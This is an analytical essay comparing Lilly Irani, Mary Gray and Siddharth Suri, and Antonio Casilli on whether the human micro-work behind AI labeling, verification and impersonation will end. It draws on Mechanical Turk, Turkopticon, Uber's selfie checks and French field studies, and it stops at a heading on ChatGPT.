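# Is the Human Labor Behind AI Temporary? Antonio Casilli Compared with Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri

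## What micro-work is, how Lilly Irani explained it, and what "temporary" can mean

Micro-work consists of short data tasks that many replaceable people do online for payment by the piece. A worker might mark the color of a product in a photo, transcribe a snippet of speech or decide whether an image is pornographic, often for a few cents. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) buy a lot of micro-work because machine-learning programs learn from examples, which people often have to label first. People also check what the programs produce and sometimes do work that customers think is automated. Data work is a broader term for all paid human work that produces, labels or checks data for AI, including long and skilled tasks. But with few exceptions, employers split data work into fragments and pay for it by the piece, according to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial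 Intelligence* (2024), a study of four countries.

Scholars disagree about whether this work will last. One reason to expect it to end is that people label photos because software can't, and software keeps improving. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri argued in *Ghost Work* (2019) that each task does end but that automation keeps creating new ones. The sociologist Antonio Casilli holds that human work is structural, meaning that the way companies produce AI requires it. Lilly Irani studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace that made micro-work famous, before either account appeared. She is a communication scholar at the University of California, San Diego, and had earlier designed software interfaces at Google.

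### How Mechanical Turk worked

Mechanical Turk began as a way to fix Amazon's own shopping site, which had many duplicate pages for single products. The company's engineers had called the problem "insurmountable" for AI. Instead of hiring temporary staff, as Irani recounts in *Microworking the Crowd* (2012), they built a website where people could check products from their own computers, all at the same time, for a fixed sum per product. Amazon opened the marketplace to other employers in 2005. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, presented it at MIT the next year alongside rented data storage and computing power, and described it as "human-as-a-service". According to Verso Books' *The Mechanical Turk*, he also called it microwork and gave the example of paying someone a penny to tell you whether there was a human in a photo.

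An employer, or "requester" in Amazon's vocabulary, needed little more than a valid credit card. The requester wrote a short web form, such as a photo with a question under it, supplied the material for anywhere from ten to ten thousand tasks, and set a price per answer. Irani (2015), in *The cultural work of microwork*, stresses that a requester could post tasks by hand or have a program post them through an API, a fixed set of commands that one piece of software uses to call on another. The requester also set filters, such as the worker's country and "approval rate", the share of past tasks that earlier requesters had accepted and paid for. Only workers who passed the filters saw the task, which appeared in a long list with a brief description, a price and a sample. A worker picked it, did it and sent back the answer. The requester received it as a row in a spreadsheet or a value in a running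 program, labelled with a string of letters and numbers instead of the worker's name.

The requester then had thirty days to decide whether to pay, and Amazon asked for no justification. The participation agreement gave requesters the rights to the work either way, so they could reject an answer and still use it. Irani and Silberman call this wage theft in their 2013 paper *Turkopticon*. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which could cut off access to better tasks. Amazon classed the workers as independent contractors, so minimum-wage law didn't cover them, and experienced workers often made a few dollars an hour. Amazon paid workers outside the United States and India in its own gift certificates.

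Companies paid people at home for small pieces of data processing before Amazon did. Irani and Silberman point to a 1985 American court case about a company that mailed out cards with names on them and paid home workers for each telephone number they found. The courts ruled that those workers were employees and entitled to the minimum wage. Amazon added speed and management by software. Requesters commonly put one question to several workers and took the majority answer as true. If two people label a photo of a husky "wolf" and a third labels it "dog", the program records "wolf" and may withhold payment from the third worker, who answered correctly.

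Amazon's slogan for Mechanical Turk was "artificial artificial intelligence", meaning that people imitated software that imitates human judgment. A programmer wrote a line of code, and a worker's answer came back as if from an algorithm. The marketplace was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a chess master hidden in the cabinet. AI researchers had workers label the examples that programs learned from and do tasks that programs failed at. The robotics company Willow Garage, for instance, had them help its "autonomous" robots clean house as a stopgap until AI could recognize everyday objects.

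### Invisible workers and a tool for rating employers

Irani wrote the 2013 paper with M. Six Silberman, a programmer. They argue that *human computation*, the practice of using people's judgments as steps in a computer program, relies on the workers being invisible.

Irani's reasoning is roughly that programmers learn to use a service without asking how it works inside, as long as the right command brings the right reply. Amazon offered human workers in the same way, which was possible only if a requester with thousands of workers never had to deal with them individually. At a few cents a task, requesters couldn't have afforded that contact anyway. Dahn Tamir, who commissioned work on a large scale, told Irani that the time spent looking at a worker's email "costs more than what you paid them". The head of a crowdsourcing startup, whom she calls Rick, read complaints as data. If many workers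 disputed the same automatic check, his team would look into the check, but it rarely went back and reversed the decisions. A worker who objected could leave, and with tens of thousands of others on the site, nobody would notice.

Hiding workers was also useful outside the marketplace, as Irani saw at Google and describes in an interview (Irani and Sengul-Jones, *Difference Work*). Google's software could not always tell whether an advertisement linked to pornography or alcohol sales, so the company hired people in India to check. Irani had to design the screen that told advertisers Google was checking the link, without revealing that people were doing it. She says customers probably credited a clever algorithm, which was good for business and for the stock price.

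Turkopticon, the tool that she and Silberman launched in 2009, was meant as an interruption. They began by posting a task on Mechanical Turk itself that asked workers to draft a "bill of rights". Of 67 respondents, 35 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections and 26 wanted faster payment; only seven mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task. On minimum pay and unions the workers disagreed with one another, so the designers built around the grievances they shared. Turkopticon was an extension to the worker's web browser. It found requesters' names on Amazon's pages and put a small button beside each one. A worker who moved the mouse over the button saw how other workers had scored that requester on four points:

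- how well the requester answered messages
- how well the tasks paid for the time they took
- how fairly the requester approved or rejected work
- how promptly the requester approved and paid

Each reviewer also had to write a comment, and the site partly masked reviewers' email addresses to guard against retaliation. The scores were crude, since two dollars an hour might look generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in Ohio. The designers knew this, but someone choosing among hundreds of tasks that pay pennies has no time to read long reviews. By 2016 the tool had over 55,000 registered users and 287,000 reviews of 42,000 employers.

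That success suggests that "relies" may be too strong. Turkopticon made workers visible to each other and employers' conduct visible to workers, yet Mechanical Turk kept operating. Irani and Silberman concede that their tool helped sustain and legitimize the marketplace by making it safer to work there. It seems the system could continue with workers talking to each other, as long as no requester had to answer to them.

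### "Innovative" and "menial" work

The 2015 article turns from the workers to the people who hired them. Irani argues that systems like Mechanical Turk, besides getting tasks done, produce a difference between "innovative" workers and menial ones and make the "innovative" workers comfortable with it.

One of her examples comes from an IT blogger, Stig Hammond. A program that sorted incoming email had broken and wasn't worth repairing, so Hammond assigned the sorting to Wamique, a respected and fast-rising member of the support staff. Colleagues started calling Wamique "the Human API", and Hammond felt bad about it. People in high-technology offices like to think of them as places without hierarchy where everyone does creative work, but Wamique was doing a machine's job in plain view. Mechanical Turk offered a way to avoid this embarrassment by sending the same work to someone whom nobody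 in the office would ever meet. It also let the office staff feel more inventive. Tamir praised the freedom to try things on the marketplace, where a mistake cost "a few bucks".

Investors also had a financial reason to prefer this picture. At an industry panel, Irani heard a startup's chief executive ask whether the firm was a labor business or a software business. A venture capitalist who had invested in the hope of backing a technology company answered that software companies are valued at a higher multiple of their earnings or revenue. Firms that sold human labor therefore advertised their automated management and played down the workers.

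Irani argues that people call work "menial" because of its status as much as its content. In the early twentieth century, for example, "computer" was a job title. Women nearly always held this skilled job, and historians of the machines that followed largely left them out.

Irani's article explains why employers arranged human work as they did while they needed it, but leaves open whether they will go on needing it. The motives she identifies for using micro-workers have little to do with the limits of software, but they don't show that employers would keep using micro-workers once software could do the work. A program that labeled photos as well and as cheaply as micro-workers do would serve those motives better, because it would embarrass no one in the office and a company that ran on it really would be a software company.

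### What Irani says about automation ending the work

When Irani calls Mechanical Turk a "stopgap" for AI in the 2015 article, she is describing how technologists reconciled their use of people with the old dream of thinking machines. They saw AI as the destiny of the field, and people would fill in until it arrived. Out of context, the word can look like Irani's own forecast.

A year later she criticized that way of talking in *Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016). The journalist Jeff Howe had described the tasks on Mechanical Turk as menial clickwork that everyone wishes computers could do. Irani and Silberman write that treating the tasks as about to be automated excuses poor pay and support as a "historical hiccup soon to fade into memory". They object to how the forecast is used, and their point would stand even if the forecast were right, because someone who earns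 two dollars an hour this year still has to pay rent now, even if software will do the job in ten years.

Her fullest discussion of automation in general is a review of *Heteromation*, a 2017 book by Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi. Heteromation is their term for automation that leaves people working at its margins, often unpaid, while a company collects the value. Irani's review (2021), in *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, discusses at length the "self-service" banking kiosks that Brazilian banks placed in shops. Customers often could not use the kiosks alone, so shopkeepers helped them, fixed problems and gave advice, but received none of the value the banks gained from this. Similarly, Paro, a robotic seal sold as a companion for the elderly, held its users' attention only when human caregivers prompted them. Irani agrees with Ekbia and Nardi that stories about automation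 erase such work. She faults them for neglecting feminist scholars and scholars of race who study whose skills people regard as fit for automation, and for passing over social movements that already fight for control of technology. She does not say whether the shopkeepers and caregivers will one day be unnecessary, and these cases could not settle that, because they show only that particular machines needed help at a particular time.

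Her latest position is in Irani (2025), *Turkopticon*, a chapter on the project's history from 2009 to 2024. She calls the workers' labor "essential to the production of artificial intelligence and machine learning", citing two of her pieces from 2015, including the essay "Justice for 'Data Janitors'". "Essential" describes what AI production requires now. Neither this chapter nor the earlier review nor the 2015 article predicts that the work will end or that it will go on forever.

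The chapter records how the work and the workers' situation changed. After ten years of reviews, Amazon had done nothing about the practices they documented, and from 2019 Irani helped a committee of workers take over the project. They campaigned against "mass rejections", in which a requester collects a large batch of answers and refuses to pay for any of them. In 2022 a company called AI Insights did this with 70,000 penny tasks. Six months later Amazon admitted that the rejections were wrong, but it would not compensate the workers. By 2024 Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place for the data labeling behind AI, and many of its workers were also doing similar tasks on other platforms. The committee decided to campaign for data workers everywhere. Someone who had watched only Mechanical Turk might have thought the work was disappearing when it was spreading to other platforms.

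### Three meanings of "temporary"

Suppose a company wants software that finds dogs in photos. In the morning it posts 10,000 photos and asks workers whether each one contains a dog. By evening the batch is finished, and the workers must look for something else to earn from. Their job was temporary in the sense that it was insecure and lasted only as long as a task or a batch of tasks. Irani and Silberman meant this when they wrote of "hyper-temporary jobs" in 2013, and most of Irani's evidence is about work that is temporary in this sense.

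A year later the software finds dogs reliably, and nobody pays people to do it. Spotting dogs was a temporary task, meaning one that people stop doing once software can do it. But the company now wants the program to tell a husky from a malamute, or to judge from a dog's posture whether it is about to bite. That requires new labels, so the company posts another batch. The need for human data work is much broader than any job or task, and it would be temporary if AI production as a whole one day stopped depending on that work. In this example, the jobs lasted a day and the task lasted a year, and the need is still there.

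Micro-work can continue indefinitely even if every kind of task eventually ends. For example, if each kind lasts three years and a new kind appears every year, three kinds are always under way.

Inferring that the need is permanent would be just as wrong. The software that learned to find dogs might be able to learn the breeds without new human labels, which would end the sequence. The need can also shrink greatly without vanishing, because the same three kinds of task could occupy a million people or fifty veterinarians. Jobs can also be temporary even when the task continues. If the software had never learned to find dogs, workers would still have had no security, because each batch would have ended in the evening and another would have started the next morning.

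Gray and Suri accept that individual tasks are temporary but, like Casilli, deny that the need for human labor is. It would count against all three if a company whose program already recognizes dogs could move on to identifying breeds without human help. The program's success with dogs is not enough, because it shows only that one task was temporary.

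## Gray and Suri: each task ends, but new ones keep appearing

Gray and Suri expect new tasks because of what they call the "paradox of automation's last mile". The last mile is the gap between what people can do and what computers can do. They write in *Ghost Work* that "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans." Ghost work is their term for paid human work hidden behind services that look automated. It includes micro-work as well as longer jobs such as captioning videos or finding sales leads.

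### How the cycle runs

Suppose a search engine has to find pictures of a "camelback couch", which has a curved back. When Gray and Suri were writing, the software needed at least a few hundred pictures labeled by people, so companies paid workers by the task to do the labeling. A program used the labels as training data, comparing each new picture with the labeled ones to judge whether it looked more like the camelbacks or the rest. As with the dog photos, once the program becomes reliable, the labelers have to find other work, and the engineers pay people to do something else that software can't yet do.

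People also step in while a service is running. During the 2012 presidential campaign, Mitt Romney used the phrase "binders full of women", which became a hashtag and quickly climbed Twitter's list of trending topics. Twitter needed people to judge right away whether this was a hack, a glitch or real interest. Such answers solve the immediate problem and can also help train the software. New tasks come from changes in the world as well as from new products. Slang, hurricanes and tax reforms can make software fail at a job it used to do well.

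Gray first described the cycle in a 2015 blog post, *The paradox of automation's "last mile"*, on the site of the Social Media Collective, her research group at Microsoft. She wrote that automation is hard "not because of its technical barriers" but because each solved problem leads people to notice another need they would like to automate. But a new need creates work for people only if software can't meet it, and the book gives much more space than the post to what software can't do.

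Gray and Suri also appeal to history. In a 2017 *Harvard Business Review* article, they wrote that the blend of AI and human help "isn't going away anytime soon" and that automation has created human tasks since the machine lathe, according to the Social Media Collective's *Just how artificial is Artificial Intelligence?* (2017). In their book, they add the examples of nineteenth-century farm families who assembled matchboxes for pennies and the medical transcription that companies sent abroad in the 1990s. This history is decent evidence about machines that do one thing, but software might take over the new jobs it creates, which a lathe couldn't do.

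### The driver who shaved off his beard

Gray and Suri describe a task that arises during an Uber ride in Chicago. Since 2016, Uber has compared drivers' selfies with their photos on file as a security check. Sam, the driver, shaved off his beard the night before, so his two photos don't match. The software suspends his account while a passenger, Emily, is waiting for him, and sends both photos to CrowdFlower, a company that distributes small tasks to online workers. CrowdFlower passes them to Ayesha, who is at her kitchen table in Hyderabad, India. With a timer running on her screen, she sees the same brown eyes and dimpled cheeks in both photos and clicks "okay", which lets Sam pick up Emily. If Ayesha's answer fails a review, she earns nothing and has no real way to complain.

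Gray and Suri say that about one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day, depends on such an exchange. They imagined this particular scene. They had spent time with Ayesha and workers like her but "never saw" her do the check. In a later podcast interview, This Anthro Life's *The Ghost in the Machine is Not Who You Think* (2021), Gray said they had met people who did this kind of verification.

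Now suppose that face matching improves and the software needs help with one pickup in 1,000. If the number of rides stays the same, the daily checks fall from 13,000 to 1,300, and rides would have to grow tenfold to bring the lost work back. The task could also end if robotaxis replace drivers, because there would be no driver's selfie to check. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run.

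By Gray and Suri's reasoning, Uber would then need people for something else, perhaps to guide a robotaxi around a blocked street. The example makes that plausible, since the photo check was new work that came with a new feature. But it doesn't show how much work would follow, since fifty people helping lost robotaxis would be enough to confirm the paradox. In the same introduction, Gray and Suri make the bolder prediction that as companies offer digital assistants that manage calendars and book flights, "we'll need more and more people" to step in.

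### What the study can support

The book draws on five years of research, which began in 2013, in the United States and India, the two countries with the largest pools of such workers. Gray and Suri and their team carried out more than 200 interviews and dozens of behavioral experiments. They compared four platforms:

- Amazon's Mechanical Turk
- the Universal Human Relevance System, which Microsoft built for its own use
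- LeadGenius, a startup whose workers find sales leads
- Amara, a nonprofit site for translating and captioning videos

They also collected 1,729 surveys across the four platforms. Depending on the platform, between 46 and 71 percent of workers said money was their main reason for doing the work. The others named reasons such as learning skills or being their own boss. Most people who tried a platform soon left, and a small core did most of the work.

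Lakshya, a former mechanical engineer in Delhi who was paralyzed from the waist down in an accident, belonged to that core. In one month he worked almost 200 hours on Microsoft's platform, completing more than 150 tasks an hour. He sorted news stories, reviewed adult content, compared British and Indian voices and trained chatbots to distinguish questions from statements. His case is good evidence of how the cycle could keep going, because someone like him can stay while the kinds of task change, and a company can move to its next problem without hiring anyone.

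Gray and Suri's research can't show that the cycle will keep going. To show that, someone would have to follow many tasks from the day a company first posts them until software takes over, and then count the tasks that replace them. Even then, a researcher who studies the platforms would see only the new uses of AI that needed people, because companies post tasks there when their software has failed. The researcher would miss the uses that software handled from the start.

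### Will software keep falling short?

The paradox will continue only if people keep wanting new things automated, software fails at those things at first, and paying people is the cheapest way to make up for the failures.

I would expect no shortage of wants.

 

Gray argued in the Social Media Collective post that there are as many automation problems as there are views of what people need. But paying people is only sometimes the cheapest remedy. Uber, for example, could have told Sam to upload a new photo and wait. Gray and Suri answer that customers expect a response within seconds, so a company needs workers its software can call on immediately. Their answer is persuasive when a failure would lose the company a customer, as long as the workers' pay stays low.

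The most doubtful assumption is that software will fail at each new use. Gray and Suri defend it by comparing everyday tasks with the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion in 2017, but Go has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. Choosing the best wedding venue is different because nobody can list everything that matters, couples want different things, and there is no training data for the right choice. People therefore have to supply the broad knowledge of the world that the software lacks.

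Gray and Suri get one detail of the Go story wrong. They describe a later version, AlphaGo Zero, as learning from AlphaGo's experience, which included human games, but it learned by playing against itself, without any examples from human games. This was possible because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rule exists for wedding venues, so their contrast between the two still holds.

Gray and Suri's own interviews raise a harder problem, which is that workers may start out without the knowledge the software lacks. Justin, a stay-at-home father who labeled couches, didn't know what a camelback couch was and spent a long time looking up such terms on Google. Kala, who sorted phrases in Bangalore for Microsoft's platform, asked her teenage sons whether one phrase was indecent. Both were good at finding what they didn't know, and a program that can search and read might be good at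 that too. In the wedding venue example, a stranger on Mechanical Turk doesn't know the couple's taste either.

The cycle also assumes software that learns one task at a time. A sufficiently general system could take a new instruction in plain words and follow it from the start, without anyone labeling examples for that purpose. It wouldn't have to succeed every time to change the outcome. The number of people at work at any moment is roughly:

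new uses per year × share of them that need people × years until software takes over × people per use

In an invented example, companies think of 100 new uses a year, 80 percent of them need people, and each of those employs 500 workers for three years. At any one time, 120,000 people have work. If a more general system cuts the share to 10 percent and the time to six months, that number falls to 2,500. New tasks would still keep appearing, but companies would have to think of 48 times as many new uses to keep 120,000 people in work.

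But people may be supplying the examples and judgments that make a system general. According to Rutgers University's account of a 2026 study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol, AI labs' demand for expert data has created a new gig economy in which a few large firms hire experts by the hour. The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of white-collar workers who produce such data. According to Longreads's summary of his article, companies extract the expertise of one profession and then move on to the next. That looks like the couch cycle, with lawyers in place of couch labelers. It fits Gray and Suri's prediction so far, but new tasks could also keep appearing for a while even if the work were going to end later.

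In the 2021 interview with This Anthro Life, Gray came closest to answering the objection about general systems. She said that people can think on the spot, act without prior information and communicate with empathy, and that technologists had been "thinking about replacing the wrong thing". Her examples were serving coffee and helping someone understand their health. Her reply is stronger for that kind of work than for most micro-work. For example, Ayesha never speaks to Sam and has no chance to show him empathy through the platform.

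### How much they claim

Gray and Suri give a reason to doubt that the work will end, but they don't say that it never will. They write that "we can't be sure" whether anyone will ever complete the last mile, because the finish line moves as people dream up new applications. Some readers have taken them to predict that people will be needed forever. In a 2019 review of the book for Jotwell, for example, the law professor Matt Bodie reads them as holding that people "will always be necessary" for appropriate and meaningful results. The word "always" in their statement of the paradox, which comes just after the "we can't be sure" passage, encourages this reading.

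In the 2015 post for the Social Media Collective, Gray put the hardest problems in automation "several decades away (at least)", which points to the 2040s or later. She argued that even people who think machines will eventually do most work should use the decades before then to rethink employment. She complained that people treat these jobs as "temporary and marginal", always secondary to "real jobs". Like Irani and Silberman, she objected to using the turnover of tasks as an excuse to ignore the workers.

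Gray was more confident about the present. In 2019 she said she would be "hard-pressed to find" a business selling itself as AI that had not relied deeply on ghost work to build its basic product, or did not still rely on it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Silicon Valley's successes are fueled by an underclass of 'ghost workers'*. Two years later, during the pandemic, she repeated the paradox at a roundtable described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Robots are Coming, but We'll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass*. Her example was content moderation, where the right answer often depends on interpretation.

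### What they want for workers

The book ends with proposed reforms, which Bodie lists in his Jotwell review. Gray and Suri want workers to be able to talk and collaborate, and to take their ratings and work history from one platform to another. They propose a code of good work for platforms and their customers, and a safety net through public benefits or a universal basic income. They would also let unions or similar bodies match workers with jobs and settle disputes over pay. They want a legal definition of employment that doesn't center on full-time work, though Bodie complains that they leave the definition vague.

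Several of these reforms attach protection to the person instead of the job, which suits someone whose task may end next month and who will then do another somewhere else. At a bookstore talk that Harvard Law School reported, Gray put universal healthcare first and said that employees of big technology companies should demand it. She called the value of labor a political and moral question that markets won't settle. There is also an economic reason to start with healthcare. Publicly funded healthcare doesn't raise the price of a task, and a higher price would give companies more reason to automate it. Such healthcare would also still help workers if the forecast turned out wrong and the work disappeared.

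By 2025 Gray had turned to people in ordinary jobs. In *The Future of Workers and AI*, Gray (2025) describes large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as built from countless examples of other people's decisions. Workplace software records more such decisions every day. She wants workers to control this data and bargain over it collectively, and calls it the most valuable bargaining chip they could get. Her team is working with community health organizations in California on data trusts, which would let clients check how others use their information and withdraw their consent.

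The essay describes a different way for AI to depend on people, though it makes no prediction about the last mile. In *Ghost Work*, a company that lacks training examples posts a task and pays someone a few cents to make them. If employers can collect the examples from work that people are doing anyway, they may not need to post the task. A nurse whose notes help train a model is still supplying human judgment, but nobody has hired her to do data work.

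## Casilli: AI production has a lasting need for human work

Casilli would probably count the nurse's notes as labor for AI, although nobody hired her to produce data. His category of digital labor covers activities that companies break into standard tasks and turn into data, whether or not they pay for them. *Waiting for robots* (Casilli, 2021) includes on-demand work (such as driving for Uber), micro-work, and what it calls "social networked labor". The last type includes both the moderators whom social media companies pay to remove violent videos and the unpaid users who like a friend's photo.

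The essay shares its title with his main book, which came out in French in 2019 and in an updated English edition in 2025. The title alludes to Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, in which Godot never arrives, and Casilli, a professor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, thinks full automation won't arrive either. According to The Tall Rob Report's *Waiting for Robots* (2025), he writes that workers are replaced by "other humans, who are hidden from view, underpaid, and facing work instability".

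Casilli makes his most careful case for a lasting need for human work in a paper with Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville, which covers only micro-work.

### The French study

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, ask which micro-tasks fill gaps that technology will probably close and which meet lasting needs. They think policy depends on the answer, because short-term measures would be enough if the work were temporary. Irani and Silberman would presumably disagree, since badly paid workers have to pay rent whether or not the work will last.

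The team did its research in France in 2017 and 2018, partly to get away from Mechanical Turk, which few people use outside the United States. It drew on:

- 908 questionnaires that workers on a French platform, Foule Factory, completed as a paid task
- follow-up interviews, to which the team invited 72 of those workers
- interviews with 14 French workers on international platforms and three African workers who served French clients
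- interviews with three French clients and platform owners
- an inventory of platforms and data companies, compiled from their websites, press kits and news reports

For this paper, the researchers used only one question from the survey, which asked people to describe the last task they had done. The answers are a good guide to what companies were buying in 2018, but the team didn't follow any task over time, so they can't show what companies would later stop buying.

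The researchers began the fieldwork expecting the need for human work to last, and did not set out to test whether it would. They expected this partly because of the theory of heteromation and partly because machine learning uses so much data. They had also expected to find people preparing data for AI, but the interviews revealed people doing two other jobs as well.

### Preparation, verification and impersonation

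Preparation means producing and labeling examples for a program to learn from. Many respondents had recorded themselves reading short French sentences aloud. In a variant of this task, workers gave five ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather. Companies need many voices for this, and workers abroad can't easily supply French accents or the names of French celebrities. Tubaro and colleagues therefore expect the task to change little over time, whereas Gray and Suri expect each task to end.

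Other workers circled tomatoes in photos of salads. One guessed that the labels would go into a nutrition app. Another, whom the researchers call D., was baffled: "I think everyone knows what a tomato is, I hope."

By the time of the study, software could already tell a dog from another animal in a photo, so companies wanted finer labels, such as images in which a worker had assigned every pixel to an object. Some platforms gave workers a rough outline drawn by software, which they only had to adjust. The researchers conclude that technology transformed the work without eliminating it. But someone who adjusts outlines can presumably finish more photos in an hour, so labeling the same number of photos would take fewer people. The researchers also cite an industry forecast that the market for producing and labeling data would grow from over $500 million in 2018 to $1.2 billion in 2023, but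 spending can rise without any increase in the number of workers.

Verification begins once a system is in use. J., a transcriber, spent six months checking the French version of a large technology company's virtual assistant. She listened to recordings of users without their knowledge and compared each recording, usually between three and 15 seconds long, with the assistant's transcript. She corrected mistakes and tagged noises that might explain them, so that engineers could improve the software.

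In impersonation, people do the work in place of the algorithm. A student told the researchers about his internship at a start-up that claimed to recommend luxury trips by analyzing customers' social media. In fact, workers in Madagascar did everything, and the company used no machine learning. Impersonation can also be a stage in building real software. The founders of Julie Desk, a French service that schedules meetings by email, spent eight months answering every request themselves to learn what customers asked for, then had an algorithm written. By their account, it got 80 percent of the work right and people corrected the rest, but an operator still approved every reply before it went out.

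By then Julie Desk's operators were doing verification as well as impersonation. The researchers acknowledge that the roles overlap and that qualified employees sometimes do the impersonating. Julie Desk is therefore good evidence that an "automated" service can need people for a long time, but weaker evidence that it needs micro-workers.

### Why the need might last

Tubaro and colleagues admit that if they had looked at preparation alone, they might have thought AI needed people only in its early years. They give three reasons for thinking otherwise.

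The researchers argue that most uses of machine learning need new data because conditions keep changing. A voice assistant trained in 2018, for example, won't recognize the names of singers who became famous in 2020. They infer a "steadily growing need for humans to produce data". But new data doesn't always require new paid work. The assistant's maker could get the singers' names from music catalogs or from users who repeat a failed request.

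They also argue that someone will always have to check what AI produces, even if programs come to need fewer labels. This is more persuasive, because a company can't know that its system still works without checking it. But the checker doesn't have to be a person. A program that forecasts rain, for example, can compare its forecast with the next day's rain gauge reading. J.'s work was harder to replace because no instrument could measure what a user had really said.

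The remaining reason is that companies will gain by using people as long as people somewhere do a task more cheaply than AI. At the prices the paper gives, a small company might prefer people. Putting an image in a simple category cost one or two cents, drawing a box around an object cost less than ten cents, and a pixel-level label cost a few dollars.

Suppose a start-up needs 100,000 pixel-level labels at $3 each. The labels alone would cost $300,000, before any spending on computers or engineers. If the start-up instead paid people 50 cents to handle each request, and had only 1,000 requests a month, it would take 50 years to spend that much. With a million requests a month, it would take less than three weeks, and building the software would look much more attractive. This suggests that impersonation will keep appearing in small and new services, but that successful ones have a strong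 reason to stop.

Companies can also hire people because they are cheap, even when AI production doesn't need them. The luxury travel company used workers in Madagascar instead of AI, so they weren't helping to produce AI. Companies like it could keep hiring for decades without showing that AI production depends on people.

### From "only under these conditions" to "never"

The researchers conclude that AI has a structural need for human work only if it remains based on statistical learning, in which programs find patterns in data, and investors keep putting money into it. If enthusiasm faded, they write, demand for all three kinds of work "might plummet". They add that the work need not always take the form of micro-work on platforms.

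The condition about statistical learning may be too loose, because the need for people could shrink a lot even if AI still relies on statistical learning. For instance, the researchers thought reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, suited only special domains such as games. Five years later, Casilli's *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited its use in ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning is still statistical learning, but how much human labeling it needs depends on where the feedback comes from.

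Casilli drops the conditions when he writes alone. In the 2021 essay, he concludes that our systems "will never be 'fully' automated" and "will always require some level of human intervention." He makes an even stronger claim in the French edition of his book. In a review of that edition, *En attendant les robots. Enquête sur le travail du clic*, Besson (2021) quotes him as calling truly autonomous intelligent systems a "logical impossibility". He argues that human intelligence keeps adapting to new practices, so any artificial copy will need constant updates that only humans can make.

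That argument doesn't prove that AI will always need hired workers. People will keep inventing slang, and a program that never updates will fall behind. But a program could learn new slang from what people post. It would still depend on the people who coined the words, but nobody would have to hire them to explain what the words mean.

His later statements vary in strength. When the English edition appeared, Casilli (2025), in *My New Book ‘Waiting for Robots’ Is Out Now*, wrote that AI "requires and will continue to require human labor to function". The publisher's description, which Casilli (2024), in *[BIG ANNOUNCEMENT] New Edition of “Waiting for Robots*, reproduced, uses the softer phrase "and likely always will". In the 2025 chapter, complete automation "may be an unattainable goal". The 2020 version is the easiest to defend because it specifies what would make it false.

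### How much human work is "some level"?

Elevators lost their operators long ago but still need mechanics, so they aren't fully automated in the 2021 essay's sense. According to *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots* (Lamoureux, 2025), Casilli's revised introduction similarly compares AI to used cars, which need maintenance to stay on the road. These comparisons make it plausible that AI will always need some human work, but a few well-paid engineers could be enough to do it. Casilli warns about a much larger workforce of badly paid people spread across the world.

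AI could continue to need human work while employing far fewer people. If Julie Desk came to trust its software and had people check only one reply in a hundred, the service would still need human intervention, but most of its operators would have lost their work. Tubaro and colleagues expect AI sales to grow and create more checking work. That growth could make up for the loss, as it could with Uber's photo checks, but the French study measured neither the growth nor the loss.

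The size of the workforce is uncertain even at a single moment. In a 2020 review for La Vie des idées, Martin Gibert cites the book's figures of a hundred million micro-workers worldwide, 260,000 of them in France. Besson found estimates of digital labor in the same book ranging from 40 million people to several hundred million. He admired Casilli's knowledge of the subject but complained that piling up examples proves nothing. His complaint is fair when the examples have to support a forecast, but they do show that the work exists and that companies hide it, which many readers in 2019 would not have known.

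### Are the users working too?

Casilli counts unpaid users as workers, which makes his claim much harder to refute. His best-known example is reCAPTCHA, the test that asks website visitors to show they aren't bots. In the early 2010s, visitors typed distorted words that software couldn't read in scanned books, so they were also transcribing texts for Google Books. Luis von Ahn, who invented the system, called its users a "workforce" in 2008. Google later switched to pictures of traffic lights and vehicles, which helped its sister company Waymo develop self-driving cars. A group in Massachusetts sued in 2015 to be recognized as Google's employees, and lost.

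Casilli anticipates the objection that these people receive a service in exchange. He replies that the service is sometimes barely a product. Facebook's automatic translations, for example, came with a button that let users suggest a better version, and their suggestions trained the translator. Gibert thinks Casilli overlooks how much people value free services, and he considers sharing some information for them "still a good deal".

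Other critics see users as enthusiastic amateurs who contribute for pleasure. Casilli replies, as Pallez reports in *Le digital labor* (2019), that only about one percent of users are active in that way, and that platforms profit mostly from everyone else's profiles and interactions. He also points to "click farms", where people earn money by liking pages. If a paid like is work, he argues, an unpaid one must be work too. That doesn't follow, since a film extra may be paid to sit in a café, but the café's ordinary customers aren't working. Housework, which Casilli discusses in the 2025 chapter, is a better precedent. Feminist scholars argued that it was labor even though it was unpaid, so the lack of a wage can't settle the question.

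Suppose Casilli is right that users perform digital labor when they post online. AI would then still depend on digital labor even if every paid data-labeling platform closed tomorrow and AI companies trained their programs only on users' posts. Gibert suggests that challenging this broader claim would take something like AI that learns from the weather or from animals. Most AI that people care about will go on learning from human behavior in some way, so this version of the claim is almost impossible to refute. It also doesn't predict whether micro-workers will have any paid tasks next year.

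Casilli has good reason to study paid and unpaid activity together, because companies move tasks between them. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he cut the staff from 7,500 to about 1,000 and left much of the checking of posts to users. Counting only paid moderators would have missed the work that users took on. Lamoureux reports that the English edition treats the layoffs and the shift to users as a case of breaking work into small tasks for interchangeable people.

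Uber has moved in the other direction. In October 2025 it announced a pilot in the United States that would pay drivers for small data tasks, such as uploading photos to train AI, while they waited for passengers. Casilli (2025), in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*, comments that the company had taken data from drivers for years and that only the payment was new. He doubts the drivers will gain much, because his research group found that labeling data pays between $6 and about $120 a month. Drivers who label photos between rides could also compete with existing micro-workers for the same tasks.

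### ChatGPT and the 2025 edition

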